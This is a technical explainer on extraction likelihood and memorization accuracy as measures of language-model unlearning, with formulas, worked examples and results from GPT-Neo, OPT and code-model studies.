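# Extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy as measures of language model unlearning

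## What do the two metrics measure, and how are they computed?

Extraction likelihood (EL_n) and memorization accuracy (MA) measure how much of a particular text a language model can still reproduce. Researchers use them mostly in machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) introduced EL_n, took MA from an earlier study of how models memorize, and used them together to decide when a model had forgotten a text. Both scores run from 0 to 1, though papers usually report them as percentages, and a lower score means the model reproduces less of the text.

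These scores are needed because language models sometimes recite their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed that commercial models can recite long stretches of copyrighted books, in one case nearly a whole novel. Recitation is a copyright problem for novels and a privacy problem for personal data such as home addresses, which European law gives people a right to have erased. According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL, that right can apply to the model itself as well as its training dataset if personal data can be extracted from the model. CNIL advises developers to check what the model has retained by querying it, for instance by asking it to complete an article whose text the person concerned already has.

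If the developer finds the text in the model, retraining from scratch without it would remove it. Jang and colleagues estimate that this would take roughly 900 days of computing on an A100, a data-center processor, while a small corrective update would take about a thousandth of a day. But unlike retraining, an update doesn't guarantee that the text is gone, so someone has to check.

### What the check has to work with

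A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers written θ, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next in the training text. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same opening always yields the same continuation. If that continuation matches a passage from the training data word for word, the model has memorized the passage in the sense used here.

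The unlearning method that Jang and colleagues tested is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run backwards. Write the target sequence, the text that the model is meant to forget, as $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_T)$, where T is its length in tokens. Write $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position t. The prediction error of the model on the text is

$$L(\theta, x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

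where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the true token at position t after reading the true tokens before it. Training lowers this number. Gradient ascent raises it, on the target sequence only. Nothing in the procedure fixes a stopping point: too few steps leave the text in place, and too many damage everything else the model can do. So the method needs a score to tell it when to stop.

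Jang and colleagues give examples of what such an update does. Given the first 100 tokens of a publisher's page of office addresses as a prefix, the original model completed the page exactly. After the update, it produced an invented book blurb instead. The example is persuasive, but it shows only one continuation of one prefix and provides no number to compare across texts.

Membership inference attacks, a familiar alternative, use a model's behavior to work out whether a text was in its training data. CNIL mentions them as one way to find out whether a model has learned something about a person. Jang and colleagues did not use them because they wanted to measure the risk to specific target sequences rather than a model's general privacy risk. This choice makes sense for a deletion request, where the developer typically already knows that the text was in the training data and needs to find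 out whether the model will still produce it.

### Memorization accuracy

MA is the share of tokens that the model ranks first when it has the true text before them. The formula that Jang and colleagues give for it comes to

$$\mathrm{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is 1 if the model, given $x_{<t}$, assigns its highest probability to the true token $x_t$, and 0 otherwise. The context is always the real text. If the model predicts the wrong token at position 7, it still receives the correct one before predicting position 8, so the mistake does not affect the next prediction.

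Memorization accuracy (MA) is based on a measure from *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022), which studied training rather than unlearning. The paper tracked memorization over the course of training in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it needed a measure that took little enough compute to repeat often. It used a set C of pairs (s, y), where s is an incomplete stretch of text and y is the token that follows it, and counted a pair as memorized if the model ranked y first. The measure, written M(f) for a model f, is the fraction of pairs in C that are memorized. MA is M(f) when C contains only the successive openings of one target sequence, each paired with its next token. Tirumala and colleagues called their measure "exact memorization", and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses the same name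 for the share of answer tokens that match the model's top prediction.

Jang and colleagues also remarked that MA could be seen simply as accuracy, which better describes what it measures. After "the United States of", nearly any model ranks "America" first, whether or not it was trained on that sentence. MA counts such tokens the same as those of a memorized phone number. A model therefore scores well above zero on text it has never seen, which is why they compare MA with a forgetting threshold, the same model's average MA on unseen text.

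The printed formula for MA sums from t = 1 to T − 1, so it includes a prediction of the first token from no context and never tests the last token. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (Lee, Rim and colleagues, 2024) reprints it unchanged. The natural reading is that the model predicts tokens 2 to T, which also makes T − 1 predictions, and *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that write code, prints the sum that way. On a text of 200 tokens, the two versions can differ by at most one prediction in 199, or half a percentage point. The difference matters more on a short text, or when the last token is the final digit of a password. The MA figures below use tokens 2 to T.

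### Extraction likelihood

Someone trying to extract a text would let the model generate text on its own. MA never does this, but the usual extraction test does. As Ahmed and colleagues describe it, the tester takes 100 tokens of known training data, gives the model the first 50, and records a success only if it generates the other 50 verbatim. This test splits the text at one point and scores the result as pass or fail, while EL_n splits it at many points and gives partial credit at each.

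The partial credit comes from n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens. Take a generated continuation a and a true continuation b, and let $g_1, \ldots, g_m$ be all the n-grams in a, repeats included. Then

$$\mathrm{OVERLAP}_n(a, b) = \frac{k}{m}$$

where k is how many of those m n-grams also appear in b. In words: of the n-grams that the model generated, what share occurs somewhere in the true continuation? EL_n is the average of this over prefixes of different lengths:

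$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \mathrm{OVERLAP}_n(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\, x_{\geq t})}{T-n}$$

The prefix is $x_{<t}$, the true continuation is $x_{\geq t}$ (everything from position t onwards), and $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is what the model generates from the prefix, using greedy decoding in these experiments. The output is at most as long as the true continuation, and is shorter if the model produces its end-of-text marker early. At t = 1 the prefix is empty.

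Jang and colleagues treat the prefix length as the strength of an attack, assuming that a text is easier to extract when the attacker already has more of it. A copied run must be at least n tokens long to count. They used n = 10 because they consider an extraction successful once the model produces ten consecutive tokens of the text. Chu and colleagues computed the score with n set to 3, 5 and 10.

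"Extraction likelihood" is a slightly misleading name for EL_n, which is an average overlap, not a probability, and is deterministic under greedy decoding. Jang and colleagues present it as a general likelihood of extraction that doesn't depend on a specific attack. The tester doesn't have to choose a single prefix length, but every attack in the average still prompts the model with a true prefix of the text and decodes greedily. In their list of limitations, they call varying the prefix length a naïve way to vary the strength of attacks.

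### A six-token example

Take the target sequence "the code is seven four nine" and count each word as one token, so that T = 6. Suppose that the model, with the true text so far in front of it, gets every token from the second onwards right except one: after "the code" it ranks "was" first, where the text has "is". It has made five predictions and four are correct, so MA = 4/5. (The sum as printed would swap the correct guess at "nine" for a guess at the opening "the". If the model would rather open with "it", the result drops to 3/5.)

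For EL_2 the formula runs over t = 1 to 4, which means prefixes of zero to three tokens.

| Prefix | Greedy continuation | True continuation | 2-grams that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | it was a cold grey morning | the code is seven four nine | 0 of 5 |
| the | code was changed last night | code is seven four nine | 0 of 4 |
| the code | was changed last night | is seven four nine | 0 of 3 |
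| the code is | seven four nine | seven four nine | 2 of 2 |

Given the prefix "the", the model correctly produces "code", then makes its one error, and the rest of its output diverges from the original text. It produces all three digits only when the prefix already includes "is", the token after "code". The four scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so EL_2 = 0.25.

With n = 3, the formula covers only t = 1 to 3. None of those three prefixes produces a matching 3-gram, so EL_3 = 0. The formula omits the prefix "the code is", which would make the model output the whole code.

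This last result depends on the indexing. In a 12-token example, Chu and colleagues use prefixes of one to T − n tokens, which leaves out the empty prefix and adds one longer prefix. With this indexing, the six-token text has an EL_2 of 0.5 and an EL_3 of 1/3. The difference hardly matters on long texts, because it changes only one prefix among many. On short texts, anyone comparing EL_n between two papers should first check which prefixes each paper used.

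### Why the two scores can disagree

MA and EL_n both depend on the model's top-ranked tokens, and they are related through greedy decoding. When the model continues a true prefix greedily, its context matches the real text as long as it has generated only true tokens, so its next token is the same prediction that is scored in MA at that position. The continuation therefore copies the text up to the first token that counts as an error in MA. After that, the context differs from the real text, and MA gives no information about the rest of the continuation.

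The position of the errors therefore affects EL_n but not MA, which depends only on their number. If the model is wrong at every tenth token of a 200-token text, MA is just under 90%. Only nine correct tokens in a row separate one error from the next, so no continuation can copy ten, and EL_10 is zero unless an output returns to the text after an error. If the same 20 errors fall at tokens 2 through 21 instead, MA is unchanged, but every prefix that includes token 21 yields the rest of the text perfectly, and EL_10 is 89%. A single error in the middle, at token 101, lowers EL_10 more than those 20 at the front. MA is then 99.5% and EL_10 about 61%, because every continuation that starts in the first half departs from the text at the error.

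Real models show the same gap. On the texts that Jang and colleagues chose as targets, the smallest version of OPT, a family of openly released models, had an MA of 52.9% and an EL_10 of 8.6%. It predicted more than half of the tokens correctly one at a time but seldom reproduced ten in a row.

A model's output can match the original text again after an error. Chu and colleagues give the example of a line from a file header, "This file is part of EasyBuild created by the HPC team." Given the prefix "This file", their model names a different program and a different team, but between the two names it produces the words "created by the", which count as a match despite the earlier error. Formulaic text makes such matches more likely. A model can therefore get credit for the formulaic words while getting the names wrong, and in a privacy case the names are likely to be what somebody wanted deleted.

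OVERLAP_n ignores the order in which n-grams appear, since each one counts as a match wherever it occurs in the true continuation. If a model generated the second half of a 100-token continuation before the first half, only the nine 10-grams spanning the join would fail to match, and the score would be 82 out of 91. OVERLAP_n also counts a matching n-gram every time the model repeats it. A model that kept repeating one 30-token sentence from the true continuation would score about 0.7, even if it could reproduce none of the remaining text.

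The denominator is the number of n-grams in the model's output, not the number in the true continuation. Suppose n is 10 and 150 tokens of the text remain. If the model copies ten of them correctly and then stops, its output contains one 10-gram, which matches, so the score for this prefix is 1, the same as for reciting all 150. An output of fewer than ten tokens contains no 10-grams, so the fraction is zero divided by zero. The printed formula does not cover that case, so each implementer has to choose a convention, and the choice could change the result considerably for a model that often stops early.

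### What each score costs

MA takes little compute because a language model can return its predictions for every position in the target sequence in a single pass, which supplies all the comparisons the measure needs. This is a large part of why Tirumala and colleagues chose it.

To compute EL_n, the model must generate a separate continuation from every prefix. A 200-token sequence with n = 10 has 190 prefixes, and their continuations can run from 11 tokens for the shortest to 200 for the longest, for a total of up to 20,045 generated tokens (19,855 with Chu and colleagues' choice of prefixes). A computer can process many prefixes in parallel, and outputs that end early save some computation, but the tokens within each continuation must be generated one after another. Jang and colleagues usually had a model forget 32 such texts at a time, so one complete check takes up to 641,440 generated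 tokens. The forgetting threshold requires the same computation on unseen text, for which they used 10,000 texts of 200 tokens, or up to about 200 million generated tokens per model. Later studies have looked for approximations that need less computation.

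## When does a text count as forgotten, and what did the original experiments find?

Jang and colleagues count a text as forgotten once the model reproduces it no better than it reproduces the average text it has never seen. Both scores have to pass. If D′ is a collection of unseen texts, the rule for a target sequence x is

$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) \le \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x' \in D'} \mathrm{EL}_n(x') \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{MA}(x) \le \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x' \in D'} \mathrm{MA}(x')$$

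The averages on the right are the forgetting thresholds. They are above zero because a model can correctly predict some of the tokens in a text it was not trained on, about a third of them in these experiments. To have an MA of zero, a model would have to rank a wrong token first at every position, which no competent model would do just because the text was missing from its training data.

The experiments used three GPT-Neo models. The research group EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of mostly English text, and released them in 2021. For D′, Jang and colleagues drew 10,000 texts from the Pile's validation set, matching the training set's mix of sources.

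| GPT-Neo model | EL_10 threshold | MA threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters (125M) | 4.99% | 29.94% |
| 1.3 billion (1.3B) | 5.68% | 33.27% |
| 2.7 billion (2.7B) | 5.53% | 34.02% |

These numbers depend on the choice of D′, as they acknowledge. The rule also sets no lower limit. In one run, the 2.7B model's MA on a single target text fell to 3.0%. That text counts as forgotten, even though the same model predicts about a third of the tokens correctly on unseen text. When they unlearned several texts together, they applied the rule to the batch average, so gradient ascent can stop while individual texts are still above the threshold, as *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) points out.

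### The experiments

The target texts came from Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), a contest in recovering training data from GPT-Neo 1.3B. Its organizers published 15,000 passages from the Pile, chosen because the model completes each one exactly when given a long enough prefix. The targets were therefore among the texts the model had memorized best, and many were boilerplate. The examples Jang and colleagues print include a software license, the standard notice at the head of a US Supreme Court opinion and a list of Enron email addresses.

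In the main experiment, each model had to forget 32 of these texts at once, and training continued until the batch average met both thresholds. The results are averages over five random samples of 32 texts. Each update used all 32 texts, so an epoch (one pass through the target texts) was a single update. The update size was a compromise, because larger updates lowered the scores faster but damaged the model more, and smaller ones didn't reach the thresholds within ten epochs.

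The original experiments measured the damage from unlearning with nine classification tasks, which cover commonsense, science and language questions, and four dialogue tasks. The dialogue score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's reply and a reference reply. Each cell in the table gives the value before and after unlearning, and everything except the epochs is a percentage.

| GPT-Neo model | EL_10 | MA | Classification accuracy | Dialogue F1 | Epochs |
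|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3B | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7B | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

By both metrics, the larger models could mostly recite the target texts before unlearning, but after about a dozen updates they predicted them no better than unseen texts. Larger models needed fewer epochs and lost less performance, and Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models are strong unlearners. But they saw this trend in only three models, and even the largest was small for 2022, when the OPT family already extended to 175 billion parameters.

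### What forgetting cost

The 1.3B model's average classification accuracy stayed steady, but its accuracy on some individual benchmarks changed. Averaged over the five runs, accuracy rose by 4.7 points on Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word from a long passage, and fell by 2.9 points on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. In one run, accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, dropped from 53.8% to 39.4%.

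The effect of unlearning on Lambada appears to have been large and hard to predict. The 125M model started at 37.6% and finished its five runs at 45.6%, 44.5%, 42.3%, 17.1% and 2.6%. Jang and colleagues present the gains on this task, of up to 10.1 points, as a sign that unlearning can make a model stronger, but those figures are from the best single runs.

Unlearning badly damaged the 125M model. In one of its five runs, dialogue F1 fell to 0.0. Its perplexity on Pile validation text rose from 17.83 to 577.56. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the average prediction error per token. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.) On Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose from 38 to almost 2,000.

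Classification accuracy fell by only 3.5 points in the same model, partly because it was already near chance on some benchmarks. Before any unlearning, the 125M model scored 51.8% on Winogrande, where each question has two options, and 22.0% on ARC-Challenge, where most have four. The classification average is therefore a poor measure of damage at this size.

Jang and colleagues left perplexity out of their main results because they thought it overstated the harm to the model. They argue that gradient ascent probably flattens the model's probabilities, which raises perplexity even if the same token usually remains the most likely. This explanation is plausible for the larger models, where Pile perplexity rose from 11.46 to 15.83 (1.3B) and from 10.44 to 17.93 (2.7B) while most task scores held up. It fits the 125M model poorly, since its dialogue scores also collapsed.

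Most of the damage came late in unlearning. The experiments included an earlier stopping point, when the model's scores on the target texts first dropped below those of the OPT model of the same size. The 125M model reached this point after 11 epochs on average, with a dialogue F1 of 8.0 and a Pile perplexity of 34. After six more epochs it reached the forgetting threshold, and its F1 had fallen to 2.6 and its perplexity had risen to 578. The 1.3B model's dialogue F1 was 11.6 at the earlier point, slightly above its starting value, so all of the loss came afterwards. The strictness of the threshold therefore considerably affects how much of its ability the model keeps.

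Later work treats this kind of collapse as a known weakness of gradient ascent. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) reports that the method often works on small datasets over a few epochs but is liable to make a model practically unusable if it runs for long. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) gives a similar warning. Part of the remedy is to simultaneously train the model on text it should retain. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) tried this on the same three GPT-Neo models, with texts from the same challenge. The combined method met the forgetting criteria in fewer epochs than gradient ascent at every model size, and it preserved more of the models' performance on reasoning, dialogue and Pile text.

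### Comparisons with OPT and private decoding

Jang and colleagues included OPT to represent a different way of reducing memorization: removing duplicate documents before training. They used OPT instead of the models from an earlier deduplication study because those were not public. On the target texts, OPT 1.3B had an EL_10 of 23.3% and an MA of 67.1%, far below the original GPT-Neo model's 67.6% and 92.2%. Jang and colleagues took this as confirmation that deduplication helps.

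The comparison can't establish that, because the two families learned from different data. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report that they did remove near-duplicates, and that the Pile was particularly full of them. But they used only some parts of the Pile, and added news, stories and Reddit threads. They left out the court opinions, the GitHub code, the Enron emails, the Books3 collection and the PubMed Central articles, all of which supplied target texts. OPT may have scored lower on many of those texts because they were missing from its training data.

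If so, OPT's scores are surprisingly high. An MA of 67.1% is twice GPT-Neo's threshold at that size. OPT may have seen copies of the same boilerplate elsewhere on the web. Or the target texts may be much easier to predict than average Pile text. A model retrained from scratch without them could then fail the forgetting rule, and gradient ascent would have to push the scores below those of a model that had never seen the texts. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. The duplicates that Zhang and colleagues found also raise a smaller doubt about the thresholds, since some of the "unseen" validation texts may have close copies in the training set.

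The other comparison was with differentially private decoding, which Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect what comes out of a system. The method leaves the model's parameters alone and changes how a program picks tokens from its probabilities. If q is the model's distribution over the next token and u is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, the program samples from

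$$q' = \lambda q + (1 - \lambda) u$$

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary sampling, and setting it to 0 gives random noise. In their own tests on a model of about 2 billion parameters, Majmudar and colleagues found that perplexity was more than 40% above normal when λ was 0.7 or less.

Jang and colleagues adjusted λ in private decoding until GPT-Neo met the forgetting criteria. EL_10 fell to 0.0 at all three sizes, and MA to between 21% and 27%. Mixing in the uniform distribution doesn't change which token ranks first, so the drop must come from the random sampling. Dialogue F1 fell to about 7 at every size, which they call a severe loss. That is much worse than unlearning at 2.7B, which scored 11.1, and somewhat worse than unlearning at 1.3B, which scored 8.5. At 125M, however, private decoding scored 7.3 and unlearning only 2.6. The noise also affects everything the model generates, including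 text unrelated to the targets.

### How many texts, and which ones

Forgetting 128 texts at once did much more harm than forgetting 32. Average classification accuracy fell from 49.8% to 44.1% for the 1.3B model and from 52.3% to 44.4% for the 2.7B model, so the larger model had no advantage here. Results also varied widely with the sample of texts, and the five runs of the 2.7B model ranged from 34.8% to 50.2%.

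When Jang and colleagues split the same 128 texts into four batches of 32 and unlearned them in turn, accuracy hardly fell. The earlier batches stayed forgotten, and the later ones needed only one or two epochs each. This is encouraging for deletion requests, which arrive over time, though four batches is a short sequence. Jang and colleagues suspect that the later batches needed so few epochs because texts in the challenge resemble one another. The results also fit another possible explanation, that the first round of updates made the model less prone to recite any text.

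The source of the texts also mattered. In a separate test, they ran the 1.3B model for exactly ten epochs on eight texts from a single part of the Pile, again with five samples for each part.

| Source of the texts | EL_10 before | EL_10 after | Change in classification accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 60.4 | 12.1 | −1.1 |
| GitHub (code) | 63.9 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| GitHub (licenses) | 75.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
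| Enron emails | 77.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Books3 | 70.2 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Pile CC (web pages) | 67.8 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| USPTO (patent backgrounds) | 59.4 | 0.0 | −4.5 |
| PubMed Central | 71.8 | 0.0 | −2.8 |

FreeLaw was the only source still above the EL_10 threshold on average, and its samples ranged from 2.4% to 24.1%. The Enron emails began with the highest score and ended at zero, so a high starting score did not make a text harder to forget. Jang and colleagues suggest that forgetting structured text, such as code or lists of addresses, harms a model's performance less than forgetting ordinary prose. The results in the table fit this pattern, but only tentatively, because each source has just five samples of eight texts. Much of the loss for patents comes from one sample, after which accuracy was 38.8%, compared with 44.6% to 48.4% after the other four.

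### The choice of n

Raising n in EL_n excludes shorter matches, so the score on unseen text falls. For the 1.3B model, Jang and colleagues measured thresholds of 7.85% at n = 5, 5.68% at n = 10, 4.07% at n = 20 and 2.66% at n = 40. They then unlearned 32 texts to the threshold for each n. Final classification accuracy was nearly the same in all four cases, at 49.93%, 49.93%, 49.85% and 49.88%.

The likely reason is that MA, which doesn't depend on n, was usually the last condition to be met. When the 125M model first beat OPT, its average EL_10 was 3.7%, already under the threshold of 4.99%, but its MA was 50.1%, still 20 points too high. The larger models had met neither condition at that stage, but their final scores suggest the same explanation. Unlearning stopped for the 1.3B model at an MA of 30.4%, just under the limit of 33.27%, and an EL_10 of 1.9%, about a third of its limit.

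In most runs, a tester who checked only MA would probably have stopped at about the same epoch as one who checked both measures, with far less computing. There were exceptions, such as one run of the 125M model on eight texts. It ended with an MA of 25.3%, well below the threshold, and an EL_10 of 5.0%, right at the limit, so EL_10 was probably the last to pass.

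## How have later studies used and altered the metrics?

Later studies have used EL_n and MA to score competing unlearning methods, to decide when to stop an unlearning run, and to choose which texts to unlearn. Most altered the original procedure by changing the prefixes, the value of n, or the text used to set the threshold. Two recent benchmarks replace EL_n with a different score.

### Scoring with four prefixes

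Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, used the metrics to compare unlearning methods. Their own method takes the model's original predictions, lowers the score of each true token in the target text by a fixed amount, and trains the model to match the result. This gives training a fixed goal to converge on, which gradient ascent lacks. They used the same three GPT-Neo models as Jang and colleagues and took their target texts from the same extraction challenge.

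To save computation, one later study tested only prefixes whose length is a multiple of 40 tokens. For a 200-token text, the prefixes are 40, 80, 120 and 160 tokens long, with continuations of at most 160, 120, 80 and 40 tokens. The model therefore generates four continuations and about 400 tokens per text, while the full EL_10 requires 190 continuations and about 20,000 tokens. This reduces the number of generated tokens by roughly 98%.

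How close the four-prefix average comes to the full EL_10 score depends on where the model's errors are. If the model mispredicts only token 101, both are about 61%. If it mispredicts tokens 2 through 21, the full score is 89% but the four-prefix average is 100%, because even the shortest prefix already includes those tokens. The four-prefix average doesn't measure extraction by an attacker who has fewer than 40 tokens of the text.

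Dong and colleagues applied the same shortcut to MA, where it saves almost no computation because one pass through the text already produces every prediction. The shortcut leaves only four predictions per text, so a single text can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Such scores are acceptable when averaged over many texts, but they are too coarse to check one person's deletion request.

Their printed overlap formula also differs from the original. It treats the n-grams as sets, so a repeated n-gram counts once, whereas Jang and colleagues count every repetition. If a damaged model copies 20 tokens correctly and then writes "the" 140 times, its output contains 151 10-grams, of which 11 match, for an overlap of 7%. Only 21 of the 151 are distinct, so the set version gives 11 out of 21, or 52%. One of the printed examples shows similar output, from a model damaged by gradient ascent that writes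 nothing but "the".

The main comparison used the 125M model with n = 3 and measured both EL_3 and MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human writing. The original model had an EL_3 of 20.2% and a MAUVE of 0.718. Gradient ascent reduced EL_3 to 9.2%, but MAUVE fell to 0.119. UNDIAL reduced EL_3 to 11.1% with a MAUVE of 0.674. This is a fair way to compare how much each method damages the model for a similar drop in copying, but it doesn't establish that any of them has fully unlearned the data.

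UNDIAL did not meet the original standard for forgetting, which requires both EL_10 and MA to fall below their thresholds. On the 1.3B model, its four variants ended with an EL_10 between 1.5% and 4.0%, under the threshold of 5.68% that Jang and colleagues measured, but their MA was between 71% and 80%, more than twice the threshold of 33.27%. EL_10 can be low while MA is high because a model that gets 77.7% of tokens right, with errors that fall independently, has only an 8% chance of getting ten in a row. UNDIAL may therefore preserve the model better partly because its unlearning stopped at a much easier point than Jang and colleagues required.

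### A stopping rule with a different reference

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether some texts are harder to unlearn than others. They used EL and MA to set a common stopping point, a rule they credited to Jang and colleagues. They then counted the updates each text took to reach that point and measured how far the parameters had moved.

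However, they count a text as forgotten when its scores fall below the "average EL and MA values of all samples on the initial model". Unlike the original rule, this one does not require the samples to be unseen. If the model was trained on them, the threshold is far too high. For example, if the samples were the target texts from the original experiments, a text could pass while the 1.3B model still predicted nine in ten of its tokens correctly. Any text that started below both averages would pass before the first unlearning update.

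One of their main test sets was TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. Researchers first train a model on it and then make the model forget some of the authors. Before unlearning, the model reproduced the answers it was supposed to forget with an overlap score of about 98%, so an average over such samples would be close to the maximum. The appendix may paraphrase the original rule loosely, and the experiments may have used unseen text after all. If the appendix's wording is exact, the update counts measure how quickly a text's score drops below the average for memorized text. The score could still take a long time to fall to the level of unseen text.

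### Finding and removing secrets in code

Chu and colleagues used MA both to find texts to unlearn and to check the result. They scanned about five million Python files for email addresses, passwords, keys and similar data, and found some in about 18%. They then computed MA on the sensitive strings alone, giving the model up to 128 tokens of the preceding code. They chose MA over EL_n because it takes far less computing, and the whole scan took less than six hours on one processor. For each of the two smaller models they scanned, about 7% of all training files contained sensitive strings with an MA above the threshold. They collected 10,000 files with an MA of roughly 90% or more for each of five models.

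Their unlearning method, CodeEraser, applies gradient ascent only to the sensitive strings and ordinary training to the code around them. It also constrains the model to keep its predictions on other code stable. As in the original experiments, they unlearned 32 files at a time, compared batch averages with thresholds, and averaged five runs. They required EL_3, EL_5, EL_10 and MA all to meet their thresholds. The last two columns of the table show how much of its score each model kept on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. All figures are percentages, with thresholds in brackets.

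| Model | MA before → after | EL_10 before → after | Kept, CodeEraser | Kept, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot-small (110M) | 99.7 → 18.7 (45.6) | 98.0 → 5.2 (5.5) | 102.1 | 64.1 |
| CodeParrot (1.5B) | 99.7 → 15.2 (46.3) | 97.6 → 4.7 (5.1) | 89.0 | 55.4 |
| CodeGen-350M-Mono | 99.3 → 45.1 (48.8) | 95.9 → 3.5 (5.9) | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| CodeGen-2B-Mono | 99.9 → 31.7 (53.6) | 99.7 → 6.1 (6.3) | 94.8 | 89.2 |
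| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 96.3 → 8.5 (41.0) | 75.2 → 3.7 (8.8) | 100.0 | 71.4 |

Every model fell below both thresholds, and targeting the strings did less damage than unlearning whole files. In the original experiments, MA was usually the last score to pass. Here, both CodeParrot models and CodeGen-2B ended just under the EL_10 threshold but far below the MA threshold, so a tester who checked only MA would probably have stopped too soon.

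Comparing scores at several values of n also gives a hint about what a model retains after unlearning. On unseen code, CodeParrot-small's score falls from 17.7% at n = 3 to 5.5% at n = 10, because most chance matches are short. On the target files after unlearning, it falls only from 6.7% to 5.2%, so most of the remaining matches belong to runs of at least ten tokens. This would happen if the model still recited one or two of the 32 files and almost nothing from the others.

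The thresholds are less convincing than the results. For the CodeParrot and CodeGen models, Chu and colleagues took their unseen code from projects that were newer than the models and written in languages missing from the training data, such as Rust and Lua. The models are therefore very unlikely to have seen it, but a model trained on Python presumably predicts unfamiliar Python better than it predicts Rust, so the thresholds may be too strict for ordinary Python. They may also be far too lenient for secrets. A model that had never seen a randomly generated key would predict almost none of it correctly, so an MA of 45% on such a key would be strong evidence of memorization, but the key would still count as forgotten.

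### Exact memorization and extraction strength

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, brought nine unlearning methods and 16 metrics into one software framework. Their memorization metrics include exact memorization (EM) and extraction strength (ES) but not EL_n, even though UNDIAL is one of the methods. They also tested the reliability of 12 metrics, again without EL_n, and ranked ES first and EM second.

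EM is MA computed on the answer to a question. It includes the first answer token, because the model can predict that token from the question.

ES depends on how much of a text the model needs before it can finish the rest without a mistake. Let k be the smallest number of opening tokens after which greedy decoding reproduces everything that remains. Then, for a text of T tokens,

$$\mathrm{ES}(x) = 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

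In the six-token example, "the code is seven four nine", the model produces "seven four nine" only after it is given "the code is". If k counts the tokens given to the model, k is 3 and ES is 0.5, compared with an EL_2 of 0.25 and an MA of 0.8. If k is instead the position of the first token the model has to generate, k is 4 and ES is 1/3. The formula that Dorna and colleagues print doesn't show which definition of k is meant, because it uses the tokens before position k as the prompt and compares the model's output with the tokens after k, leaving out token k.

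ES takes much less computation than EL_n because the single pass that gives MA also gives ES. From any prefix, a greedy continuation copies the text until the next error counted in MA, so k is the position of the last such error. The next table compares the scores on a 200-token text, assuming that the model's output never returns to the text after an error.

| Tokens the model gets wrong | MA | EL_10 | ES |
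|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth token | 89.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 through 21 | 89.9% | 89% | 89.5% |
| 101 only | 99.5% | 61% | 49.5% |
| 200 only | 99.5% | 97% | 0% |

The last row shows the main difference between ES and EL_n. A model that reproduces 199 tokens and misses the last one has an ES of zero but nearly the maximum EL_10, because EL_n averages partial copying over all the prefixes. For a novel or a medical record, EL_n is closer to what a reader would call a leak. ES makes more sense for a short answer such as a phone number, where one wrong digit makes the rest useless.

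In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) report extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy, along with the probability of the correct answer. They trained invented people's details into known parts of two models to check whether unlearning methods change the right parameters. The targets were email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers.

The convention for ES matters a great deal on such short answers. After two of the methods, the smaller model predicted no token of the birth cities correctly, with an EM of 0.0%, yet its ES was 66.6% instead of the zero given by the formula above. A likely explanation is that the search for k stops one token before the end of the answer, so that complete failure scores 1/T. That would average about two thirds for city names of one or two tokens, close to the observed 66.6%, and would be about 16.7% for a six-token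 answer. The other three kinds of data fit this explanation, since their ES never fell below about 16% however low EM went.

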